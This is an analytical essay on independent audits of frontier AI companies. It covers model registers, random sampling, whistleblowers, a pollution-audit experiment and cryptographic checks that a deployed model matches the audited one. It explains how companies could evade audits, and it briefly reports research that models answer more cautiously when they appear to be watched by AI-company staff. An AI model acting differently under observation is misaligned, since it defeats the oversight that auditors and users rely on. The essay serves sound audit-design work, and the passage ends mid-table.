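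Existing standards don't prevent a company from leaving a model out of an audit. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, publishes a voluntary standard called AEF-1 that sets baseline conditions for independence, access and transparency. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), AEF-1 covers access to AI systems, data and documents but doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the staff. An evaluation could therefore meet the standard even if the evaluator never spoke to anyone who might mention a missing model.

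### A register and a random draw

A company could keep a register of every model version and give the auditor the whole register. For each version, it would record when the company made it, which model it came from, who can use it and with what permissions. The register should also list deleted versions, so that a company couldn't hide a dangerous model by deleting it before an audit.

The register should also list checkpoints, at least those that somebody ran. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the one behind the incident at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

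If a manager signs the register as complete, leaving out a model becomes a false statement. Without that signature, the company has only stayed silent about the model, which laws like California's may not punish.

The auditor, not the company, should then choose which versions to test. Suppose the register lists 40 versions, two of which are unsafe, and the auditor has time to test ten with tests that never err. If the auditor draws the ten at random, the chance of missing both is (30 × 29)/(40 × 39), or 56%, so the chance of finding at least one is 44%. If the company chooses the ten and knows which versions are unsafe, it can leave both out and reduce that chance to zero.

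| Versions tested | Auditor draws at random | Company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 0% |
| 20 | 76% | 0% |
| 30 | 94% | 0% |
| 38 | 99.9% | 0% |

The company could look very open by letting the auditor test 38 of its 40 versions, without any risk that the auditor would find a problem. So readers can learn little from the number of versions tested unless they also know who chose them.

The auditor can improve on a 44% chance by drawing a fresh ten versions every quarter. If both unsafe versions stay in use, the chance of finding at least one within a year is 90%. The auditor can also test more of the versions that seem riskiest. Say eight of the 40 have broad permissions or weak safeguards, and the auditor draws five of those and five of the other 32. If both unsafe versions are among the eight, the auditor has an 89% chance of finding at least one. If both are among the 32, the chance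 falls to 29%, so this method helps only if the auditor is right about which versions are riskiest.

The company must submit its register of versions before the draw. Otherwise it could see which versions the auditor would examine and tidy them up or remove them from the list. Neither side should control the draw, because a company could reasonably suspect an auditor of picking the versions most likely to embarrass it. They could agree to use a public lottery result to select the versions.

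However, a random draw can't select a version that is missing from the register. If the company leaves off both unsafe versions, the auditor will find neither, even by testing all 38 that remain. If the company leaves off only one, ten random tests have a 26% chance of finding the other.

To look for versions missing from the register, the auditor needs another source. Brundage and colleagues suggest random samples of logs and of lineage records, which show how one model came from another. The auditor could pick log entries at random and check that the model behind each one is on the register. If an unlisted model produced 2% of the entries, a sample of 200 would have a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If it produced 0.01%, the chance would be only 2%. The company could also defeat the check by deleting the model's entries beforehand.

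### Surprise visits and private interviews

Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections only in AAL-4, but an auditor could make some kinds of surprise checks in a much cheaper audit. A visit to a data centre would reveal rows of chips but not what they were running. The auditor might learn more by turning up at the company's offices and asking an engineer to display every model then in use. The company could stop a model within minutes, so even a day's notice could be too much.

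Auditors may also need to test a model without it detecting the audit. Krywko describes research, published by Transluce in August 2026, which found that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was less keen on having people review random samples of real use, because this doesn't anticipate new problems. Auditors could review such samples and also test for problems that haven't happened yet.

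Interviews can reveal models that appear in no record. The auditor should choose whom to interview and talk to them without a manager in the room, because an engineer is unlikely to mention a hidden model in front of the manager who hid it. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, 20 of whom know about a hidden model, and half of those 20 work in a 100-person team that manages the company's chips. If the auditor interviews 15 employees at random, the chance that at least one knows about the model is 14%. If the auditor picks all 15 from the chip team, the chance is 82%, though an employee who knows must still be willing to talk.

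OpenAI's pilot terms make it harder for Apollo Research to use what employees say. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is reasonable because an employee can be mistaken about a project they know only partly. But asking the company to confirm a statement may also reveal who talked. An assessor can avoid this problem by checking the tip against the logs, if the agreed scope covers them.

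### When the company refuses

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with arbitration if the two sides disagree. They cite two financial audit standards as precedents, though those standards call for at most a qualified opinion or a disclaimer of opinion.

How much an auditor should infer from a refusal depends on how often honest companies refuse. Suppose 5% of companies are hiding a serious problem in a model the auditor asks to see. If 60% of those companies and 10% of the honest ones refuse, a refusal raises the chance of a hidden problem from 5% to 24%. That justifies investigating further, but not reporting that the model is probably dangerous.

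A fairer rule would count a model as untested until the company gives the auditor access to it. Until then, the company couldn't sell to customers who buy only from companies whose models have all passed. This puts pressure on the company without requiring the auditor to accuse it of anything.

The auditor should also publish a note of what the company withheld. Brundage and colleagues want every report to list the risks and information that the audit excluded, including any denial of access, and to explain why. For example, readers learn much more from being told that the company refused three of eleven requests, two of them about internal models, than from being told only that the audit had "some limitations".

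OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research handle redaction fairly well. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot. These terms are better than those of METR's spring pilot, in which companies could remove some material without any note.

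OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin. This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use. But readers still need to know that the flaw existed and for how long, so the assessors' report should describe the original finding as well as the repair.

### Whistleblowers

An auditor may not interview the employees who know about a hidden model. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for staff to report omissions, and bounties for those who do. At AAL-4, they propose paying people who reveal computing power the company hasn't accounted for.

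In the earlier example, ten people knew about a hidden model and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, which brought the chance of detection to almost 10%. If whistleblower protection and a bounty raised each person's chance of reporting to 5%, the chance of detection would rise to about 40%. That increase would probably deter more companies than testing a few extra models.

The bounty has to be large enough to justify the risk of reporting. If it were 10% of the fine, an employee would receive $100,000 from a $1 million fine. An engineer who might lose a well-paid job and never work in the industry again would have little reason to report for that amount. The employee would receive $60 million from a $600 million fine, but a bounty that large would also attract people with weak or invented stories. The auditor would need to check each tip before treating it as evidence, and should reward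 the employee only if it proved true. Otherwise, bounties would expose honest companies to more false accusations.

Some people inside the companies seem to want more scrutiny. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, has received donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI and led the work on assurance levels, described the donors to Fortune as "people who know where the bodies are buried". But donating is much less risky than reporting one's employer, so the donations are weak evidence of how many would come forward.

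### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to get a yearly audit from a firm they chose and paid.

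The system's written rules were sensible. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the results were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost up to about 40,000. So some auditors were probably making up readings instead of taking measurements.

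The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers put a random half of them under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees |
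| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers re-measured a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, the most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000 |

To compare the two systems, the researchers also sent engineers to re-measure pollution at some of the plants under the old one. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant looks legal but not suspiciously clean. The engineers found 19% in that range.

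Under the old system, the share of readings that auditors reported as legal was 29 percentage points higher than the engineers' share, across all pollutants. Under the new system, the gap was about 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from better auditors joining the scheme.

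Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the electricity or water of about 10% of the plants. An honest audit of an AI company might have less effect if nobody could penalise the company for the findings.

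The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They think the changes depended on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. Checks would do less if an auditor could still win business by being lenient, and random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the work. They also found some non-experimental evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped on its own. A government that copied only the random assignment for AI audits shouldn't expect an 80% improvement.

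The new system did not produce a statistically significant increase in the number of plants that submitted audits. Each year, about 30% of eligible plants submitted none. Some had closed or had reason to think they weren't eligible, while others risked a penalty. More honest auditors made the reports more accurate but couldn't report on plants that never let them in. An AI company could likewise get an honest audit of the models it declares and still hide others.

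A pollution test is also easier to repeat than an AI audit. An engineer can test the same chimney two weeks later, while a second AI auditor would need the company to provide the same model and records again. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply in other industries. Still, the experiment is much stronger evidence than a comparison of industries with different rules, because plants were assigned to the new system at random.

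### Choosing and checking the auditors

AI companies still choose their auditors, as the plants did under the old system in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says safety claims about AI rely entirely on the companies' own tests or on assessors they select. It proposes an independent clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. If the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators to companies at random, it would come close to the Gujarat reform.

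Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the company being audited to pay for AAL-3 audits. They also wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors. But the companies in the White House accord are due to hire their own auditors then, which suggests that progress has been slow.

Other industries commonly limit how much of an auditor's fees can come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. This would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few clients. An audit firm that worked only for the six companies in the accord would get 17% of its income from each if they all paid the same. It could stay under the limit by also auditing smaller AI companies.

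Auditors can have other reasons to please a company. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. But Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but other assessors might hope for a similar offer, and a critical report would make one less likely.

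Auditors who work inside a company may also become friends with its staff. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to Friday drinks find it harder to criticise their friends, and Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But an auditor who stays outside would miss much of what the company doesn't write down. Replacing auditors regularly would help, although Gujarat's three-year limit did little to keep its auditors honest when nobody checked their work.

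A random draw needs a pool of auditors that companies and the public accept. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. A company might have a good reason to object to a particular auditor, or might just want a more lenient one. The rules could let it reject one auditor for a published reason, and the clearinghouse would then draw again.

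Somebody also has to check the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who would do this under the White House accord. The question is a good one because the accord sets no standard for auditors, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would presumably gain if auditors had to be accredited.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which regulates financial auditors in the United States. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or remove their accreditation for serious failures. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access, which would resemble the surprise measurements in Gujarat. But there are only a few frontier companies, so repeating 20% of audits would mean repeating about one a year. Repeating a random part of every audit would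 be better.

The new body could become too close to the people it oversees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that much of its board should come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and that several governments should be able to appoint and remove members. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. The old system in Gujarat arguably protected polluting plants in this way, by giving them a document saying they were within the law.

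### Secrets, leaks and cost

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks if auditors get this much access. In one of the attacks on METR in 2026, hackers tried to reach its internal data through a part of its systems it had exposed by mistake. They failed, but METR (2026) considered the attack a near miss and spent more on security.

Other industries have found ways to share secrets with outsiders. When one company considers buying another, it often sends a "clean team", whose members may see confidential information but take no part in decisions where that information could give their employer an unfair advantage. They work in a "clean room", an isolated physical or digital space. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar arrangements for AI audits. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on devices that it monitors, and the company could give each auditor only part of the information.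 An auditor who leaked something could face a lawsuit or lose the right to audit.

These arrangements protect the company's secrets, but the auditor's tests also need protection from the company. If the company can watch the auditor work, it can train its models to pass the next audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments in which the company can neither see nor influence the tests. OpenAI's pilot gives assessors a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, which is probably better at preventing leaks than at keeping OpenAI from learning what they test.

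Software may eventually let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the company the tests. Brundage and colleagues report that the organisation OpenMined tried its tool for this, PySyft, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The trial used secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip that hide data even from the machine's owner. So far, PySyft has worked only on small systems that no customer uses, so a company can't yet rely on it for an audit of a frontier model.

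Cost is a bigger problem for small companies than for large ones. A $5 million audit would cost 0.025% of revenue for a company that makes $20 billion a year, but 10% for one that makes $50 million, so it makes sense to save the most demanding audits for the companies with the most capable models. The demand on engineers' time may be a bigger burden than the fee, since they have to explain their systems to the auditors when they could be building new ones.

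Secure access also makes a refusal more informative. In the earlier example, 10% of honest companies refused to show the auditor a model to protect secrets, and a refusal meant a 24% chance that the company was hiding a serious problem. Suppose a secure room removes most of those worries, so that only 1% of honest companies still refuse, while 60% of companies with something to hide refuse as before. A refusal would then mean a 76% chance of a hidden problem.

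## Can an auditor prove that the model tested is the model in use?

An auditor can get good evidence that a public service runs the model they tested. For some models, a company can now prove mathematically that a particular answer came from a particular model. The cheapest method is to compare answers from the tested model with answers from the public service. Other methods require the company to publish a fingerprint of the model, run the model on special chips, or produce a proof along with its answers.

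All of these methods test authenticity. Users noticed on their own that the released Llama 4 Maverick differed from the version on Chatbot Arena, but an auditor needs methods that also work when the models are very similar or the company is trying to hide the difference.

### Comparing answers

An auditor can save a model's answers during the audit and later put the same questions to the public service from an ordinary customer account. But a language model's output is partly random, so the same model rarely gives the same long answer twice. The auditor has to collect many answers from both the audited model and the public service, then test whether the two sets differ by more than chance.

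*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a statistical test that an auditor could use to check whether a set of answers from the model tested and a set from the model in use come from the same model. It compares two answers to the same question by counting the positions where they have the same token (a word or part of a word). If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should match about as often as answers from the same set. If they match less often, the models probably differ. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random groups, measure the difference again, and repeat this a thousand times.

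Gao and colleagues' test, using 25 questions and about ten answers to each, typically had a 77% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model by rounding its weights or added a hidden watermark to its text. They checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. The answers from 11 of them did not match those produced by the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than $1. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, since a provider may have compressed the model to save memory or made a programming mistake.

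The test works much less well if a company uses a different model for only some of the answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a Llama model with answers from a compressed copy of it. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag the genuine model alone. A company can also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Asking the model for its name doesn't help much, because the company can instruct it to give a different one.

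*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that can detect smaller changes. The auditor uses the weights of the model that the company claims to run to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest companies choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely words. These settings make all the answers more or less surprising, while a substitute model adds a few answers that are very surprising on their own. The auditor therefore finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, counts the answers that still look far too surprising, and compares this count with what honest settings produce.

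Mei and colleagues simulated audits of 200 requests in which a substitute wrote 10% of the answers. In 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution. It flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 7% of the time. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and needed a few minutes of computing on one chip. When Mei and colleagues calibrated the 2024 test the same way, it detected nothing in the settings they tried.

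But the method almost always missed one substitute, the previous release of the same model running on its developer's own platform. With long answers and default settings, it detected this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older release. This is a serious weakness for AI audits, because a company that swaps an audited model would probably use a closely related one, such as an earlier checkpoint or a version with weaker safeguards.

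An auditor can also ask a model for random numbers. Models are bad at producing them, and each model's numbers show their own patterns, such as too many of certain digits. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses these patterns to estimate what share of requests a company diverts to another model. Suppose 2% of the claimed model's answers look untypical of that model, compared with 60% of the substitute's. If 20% of the answers from the public service look untypical, the substitute probably produced (20 − 2)/(60 − 2), or about 31%, of all the service's answers.

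When two models were different enough to tell apart, this method had an average 85% chance of detecting that a substitute wrote 30% of the answers, with false alarms 1.7% of the time. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because the providers had compressed it differently or ran different low-level software. These differences were real but may have been harmless, so an auditor who finds a mismatch should ask the company to explain it before drawing conclusions. A company could also recognise the requests for random numbers, because they are unusual.

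*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that some unofficial resellers substitute other models for the ones they claim to offer from companies such as OpenAI and Google. Of the 24 model services tested, 11 failed a fingerprint check based on the model's answers, and another three differed substantially from the official model. On one set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service but about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a fingerprint check can support a claim about which model is running but can't prove it, and that it doesn't establish intent. Most of these resellers are anonymous individuals, so the results are weak evidence of how often a large AI company would do the same.

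Comparing answers also can't detect a model that the auditor never reaches. If a company sends one request in a thousand to a different model, there is an 82% chance that none of an auditor's 200 requests will reach it. If the company sends only one large customer's requests to that model, the auditor will never see its answers without the customer's help.

### Publishing a fingerprint

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight in a model changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. An auditor with access to the weights can calculate the fingerprint during the audit and publish it with the results. If the company later presents a different file as the audited model, the fingerprints won't match.

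Publishing fingerprints early also makes random selection more reliable. The company with twelve versions could publish twelve fingerprints before the auditor draws three. It then couldn't quietly improve the chosen three before handing them over. The fingerprints needn't reveal anything about the models, because the company can mix secret random data into each file before calculating its fingerprint and show that data only to the auditor.

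A fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover the rest of the system. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a wider commitment that also covers the model's hidden instructions, number format, and rule for choosing words. If the company rewrites the instructions, it has to publish a new commitment, which would make some configuration changes visible. Harmless updates would change the commitment too, so the auditor and the company would have to agree on which changes require new tests.

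Ordinary fingerprints are quick to compute. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes in a common format, and a computer that processes one gigabyte per second could fingerprint it in under 15 minutes. Commitments that support mathematical proofs can take longer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports between 124 and 142 seconds per billion parameters for models with up to 13 billion. At that rate, a 400-billion-parameter model would take about 15 hours, but the company would have to do this only once for each version.

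A company can also commit in advance to a plan for choosing a model, which Chou and colleagues recommend as a defence against cherry-picking. The plan would state which kinds of model the company will train, with which settings and data, and how it will choose among them. The auditor then checks that the final model is the one the plan leads to.

The random starting points in a company's plan could come from a public lottery held after the company registers the plan. This would make it harder to search privately beforehand, because the search would have used different starting points and the company couldn't be sure which model the plan would produce. This would work best for small models that an auditor can retrain. Nobody is likely to repeat a frontier training run just to check it, so the auditor would have to rely on records of the run.

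Fingerprints and plans identify the model the company promised to use. To show that customers are getting that model, the company also needs a way to connect the fingerprint to the running service.

### Asking the chip

Some chips can provide that connection because they have secure enclaves like those in the PySyft trial. These protected areas are also designed to stop the machine's owner from altering what runs inside them. Cai and colleagues note that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips can run AI models inside secure enclaves.

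In hardware attestation, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When the company loads a model and the software to run it, the protected system calculates their fingerprints and signs a report containing them. The auditor checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprints match those from the audit. The report can also include a key for an encrypted connection, so that customers know their requests go to the machine that signed the report. Customers' software could check the report automatically and refuse to connect if it is missing or wrong.

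*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the audit itself on trusted hardware to protect both the company's model and sensitive data. In such an audit, the auditor's tests and the company's model could go into the protected area with a program that both sides have inspected. The program would run the tests without revealing the weights to the auditor or the tests to the company. The chip would then sign the score together with the fingerprints of the model, the tests and the program. Customers could later check that the public service reports the same model fingerprint.

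This costs little in speed, at least for small models. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip:

| Measurement | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, one request at a time | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 3% |
| Wait for the first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
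| Wait for the first token, 64 requests | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |

Commercial services usually handle many requests at once, so their loss of output would be closer to 3% than 15%. But a frontier model runs on many chips that constantly exchange data, and a test on a single chip doesn't measure how much protecting that traffic would reduce output.

The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the AI company. Song points out that this means trusting the manufacturer's master keys, the chip's built-in software, and its resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signals such as how long operations take. The method also works only on chips that support it, and Song excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which is a problem when the company being audited uses them.

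*Attestable Audits* also acknowledges the dependence on hardware makers, and it cites BadRAM, a practical attack that misleads a protected processor about its memory. Such attacks matter particularly in AI audits because the company being checked may own the chips and can open the machines whenever it likes. Inspectors could seal the machines or visit them without warning, but that would add to the cost.

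Somebody also has to inspect the program behind each fingerprint, because a chip can correctly attest to a program that passes every tenth request to an unprotected machine. Cai and colleagues want the software that runs the model to be open source. If it isn't, the auditor at least needs to read the code and confirm that it produces the fingerprint in the report.

### Proving each answer

With a mathematical proof, the auditor doesn't have to trust a chip. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, answers a question, and then proves that the committed model gives that answer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the auditor learns nothing else about the model.

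A model's answer comes from a huge number of simple calculations. The company commits to all the intermediate results, and the proof system turns them into polynomials, which are expressions such as 3*x*² + 5*x* + 1. If the company did any step wrongly, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 values of *x*. So if the auditor compares them at a value chosen at random from 2 billion, the chance of missing the difference is at most one in 20 million. The auditor can therefore make a few random checks instead of repeating the entire calculation.

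Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, after spending 986 seconds committing to the weights. A model normally makes one pass for every token it writes, so proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take more than 18 days.

Llama 4 Maverick appears to be the largest model whose outputs anyone has cryptographically proved to be its own. It has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg (2026) describes in *Sable* how Anthropic's system FlashProve produces these proofs without revealing the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) converted the larger DeepSeek-V3 for such proofs but benchmarked only separate components.

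| System | Largest model | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token passage, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve-Next, 2026 | 0.6 billion with the full number of checks | 450 seconds for one proof | Designed to |

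These times are for a single chip, but the systems don't all prove the same thing. By default, a FlashProve proof confirms only the most likely next token after a passage. It doesn't check the random choice of words, and it would accept an answer that the company cut short. Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole answer, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped.

Proving an answer still takes much more computing time than producing it. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per chip at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary service needs to read the same text. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its own version of the model. That comes to about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, far too expensive for a service that answers a billion requests a day.

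An auditor could ask for proofs of only a random sample of answers, though. If 1% of a service's answers come from an undeclared model, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one that the company can't prove. At Sable's price, the 300 proofs would cost about $19. Proofs for a frontier model would cost more, but probably still little compared with the rest of an audit. The company would have to commit to its full list of answers before the auditor chose the sample, or it could leave out the ones it couldn't prove.

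Sable isn't suitable for frequent checks of a secret model, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them completely. FlashProve avoids this leak, but each of its commitments can serve at most 688,127 batches.

A bigger problem is that FlashProve and Sable verify a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. Ordinary AI services round numbers in ways that depend on the chip and on how many requests arrive together, so the same question can produce slightly different results. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right result, so both systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which changes its behaviour. In Solberg's tests, the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. On two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the converted versions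 of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

A company could solve this by serving the converted model to its customers and having the auditor test that version. If the company keeps serving the original, a proof about the converted model doesn't show which model produced a customer's answer.

Song's system is designed to work with the ordinary model instead. It records the calculation as it happens and then proves a random sample of the steps, allowing for normal rounding errors. By default, it reliably catches a company only if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong. It would therefore detect a company that sends a whole request to a cheaper model, since nearly every step would be wrong. But a company could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass.

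At this default setting, the system checks 315 samples, 105 from each of three groups. It needs that many because a company could generate proofs privately until one happened to sample only correct steps, and Song allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts. If the company had only one attempt and half the steps in a group were wrong, ten samples from that group would miss them less than once in a thousand times. Lowering the tolerated share of wrong steps from half to a tenth would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the work. The proofs also don't cover separate models that filter dangerous requests, so a company could weaken those filters without invalidating any proof.

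Checks can take much less computation if the auditor is allowed to see parts of the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that reveals the calculation along one path through the network, including the weights on that path. The protocol's commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an answer from Llama-2-7B. A check like this could suit an auditor who works in a secure room and already has permission to see the weights.

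### Hiding the auditor's questions

A company can also run its real model and change some of the answers before the auditor sees them. Godinot and colleagues designed their "oblivious audit" to make this harder. In it, the company doesn't learn which of its answers the auditor reads.

Their main example is an audit for discrimination. The auditor sends a model 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups, and compares the approval rates. Suppose the largest acceptable gap is 0.05, and the model approves 100 people in one group (50%) and 88 in the other (44%). The gap is 0.06, so the model should fail. But if the company changes two refusals in the second group to approvals, that group's rate rises to 45%, the gap falls to 0.05, and the model passes.

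Each changed answer can reduce the gap by at most 1/*n*ₘᵢₙ, where *n*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smaller group. To hide an excess of 0.01 when that group has 200 people, the company needs to change 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers. If the group had only 40 people, one change would be enough.

To catch such changes, the auditor can include check questions whose true answers they already know, for example because they asked the public service the same questions from an ordinary account. If the company's answer in the audit is different, it has probably changed that answer. The chance of catching the company is

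1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ

where *n* is the number of questions, *m* the number of answers the company changed, *k* the number of check questions, and *q* the chance that the company fails to recognise a check question. A given check question exposes the company with probability *qm*/*n*, because the company must both fail to recognise it and happen to change its answer. All *k* questions miss with probability (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ, and subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds.

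In a test of 400 questions, including 20 check questions that the company can't recognise, the auditor has only about a 10% chance of catching the company if it changes two answers. If it changes 40, the chance rises to 88%, or to 64% if the company can recognise half of the check questions. The auditor therefore wants to force the company to change many more answers.

In an oblivious audit, the two sides first agree on a much larger set of questions than the auditor will read, say 2,000. The company answers all of them and commits to its answers, so that it can't change them later. The auditor then secretly picks 400 and reads only those answers.

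The auditor reads the answers using private information retrieval, a method for looking something up in a database without revealing which entry was read. Suppose there are four answers and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends it to the company. The company multiplies each encrypted number by the corresponding answer and adds up the results, without decrypting anything. Three of the products are zero, so the total is an encrypted copy of the third answer, which only the auditor can decrypt. The company can't tell which answer it sent, and the auditor learns no more than in an ordinary audit.

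This takes little extra work. In the researchers' tests, each lookup in a small database took about a millisecond, so reading 400 answers would take less than half a second. With an 8-gigabyte database, each lookup took under four seconds. The company mainly has to answer more questions, 2,000 instead of 400, and it doesn't have to modify its model.

Because the company doesn't know which 400 answers the auditor will read, it has to make all 2,000 look fair. The main theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for it to pass with probability at least 1 − δ:

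*m* = (*d* − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ)/*n*ₘᵢₙ)) × *N*ₘᵢₙ

Here *d* is the true gap across the large set, ε is the largest acceptable gap, and *N*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smaller group in the large set. The square root is a safety margin, since the gap on the auditor's 400 questions may by chance be larger than the gap on the full 2,000.

Suppose the company wants to hide the same excess of 0.01 with a 95% chance of passing, and both groups are equally large. The margin is √(2 ln 80/200), or about 0.21, so the formula gives (0.01 + 0.21) × 1,000, or about 220 changes instead of two. The theorem shows only that this many changes would be enough, so the company might need fewer, although Godinot and colleagues treat the figure as a measure of how hard manipulation becomes. If the model approves about half of each group, a more direct estimate of the sampling error suggests that about 84 changes would be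 enough.

| Audit | Answers changed | Share changed | Caught by 20 unrecognised check questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Oblivious, direct estimate | 84 of 2,000 | 4.2% | 58% |
| Oblivious, theorem | 220 of 2,000 | 11% | 90% |

Even the lower estimate is a large improvement, but 400 questions are too few to measure an excess of 0.01 reliably. In an oblivious audit, this company would have about a 41% chance of passing by luck without changing anything. Hiding the questions stops the company from exploiting a small sample, but the auditor still needs a larger one to detect small problems.

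Godinot and colleagues tested the method on three datasets: credit card customers, the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, and Twitter posts that a model had to check for hate speech. They calculated how many answers a company would have to change to hide half of its model's gap, and how often an auditor would notice. The auditor read half of the large set, and each check question had an 80% chance of going unrecognised. Four of the seven results, with 50 check questions, were:

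| Data and groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary | Answers changed, oblivious | Caught, ordinary | Caught, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
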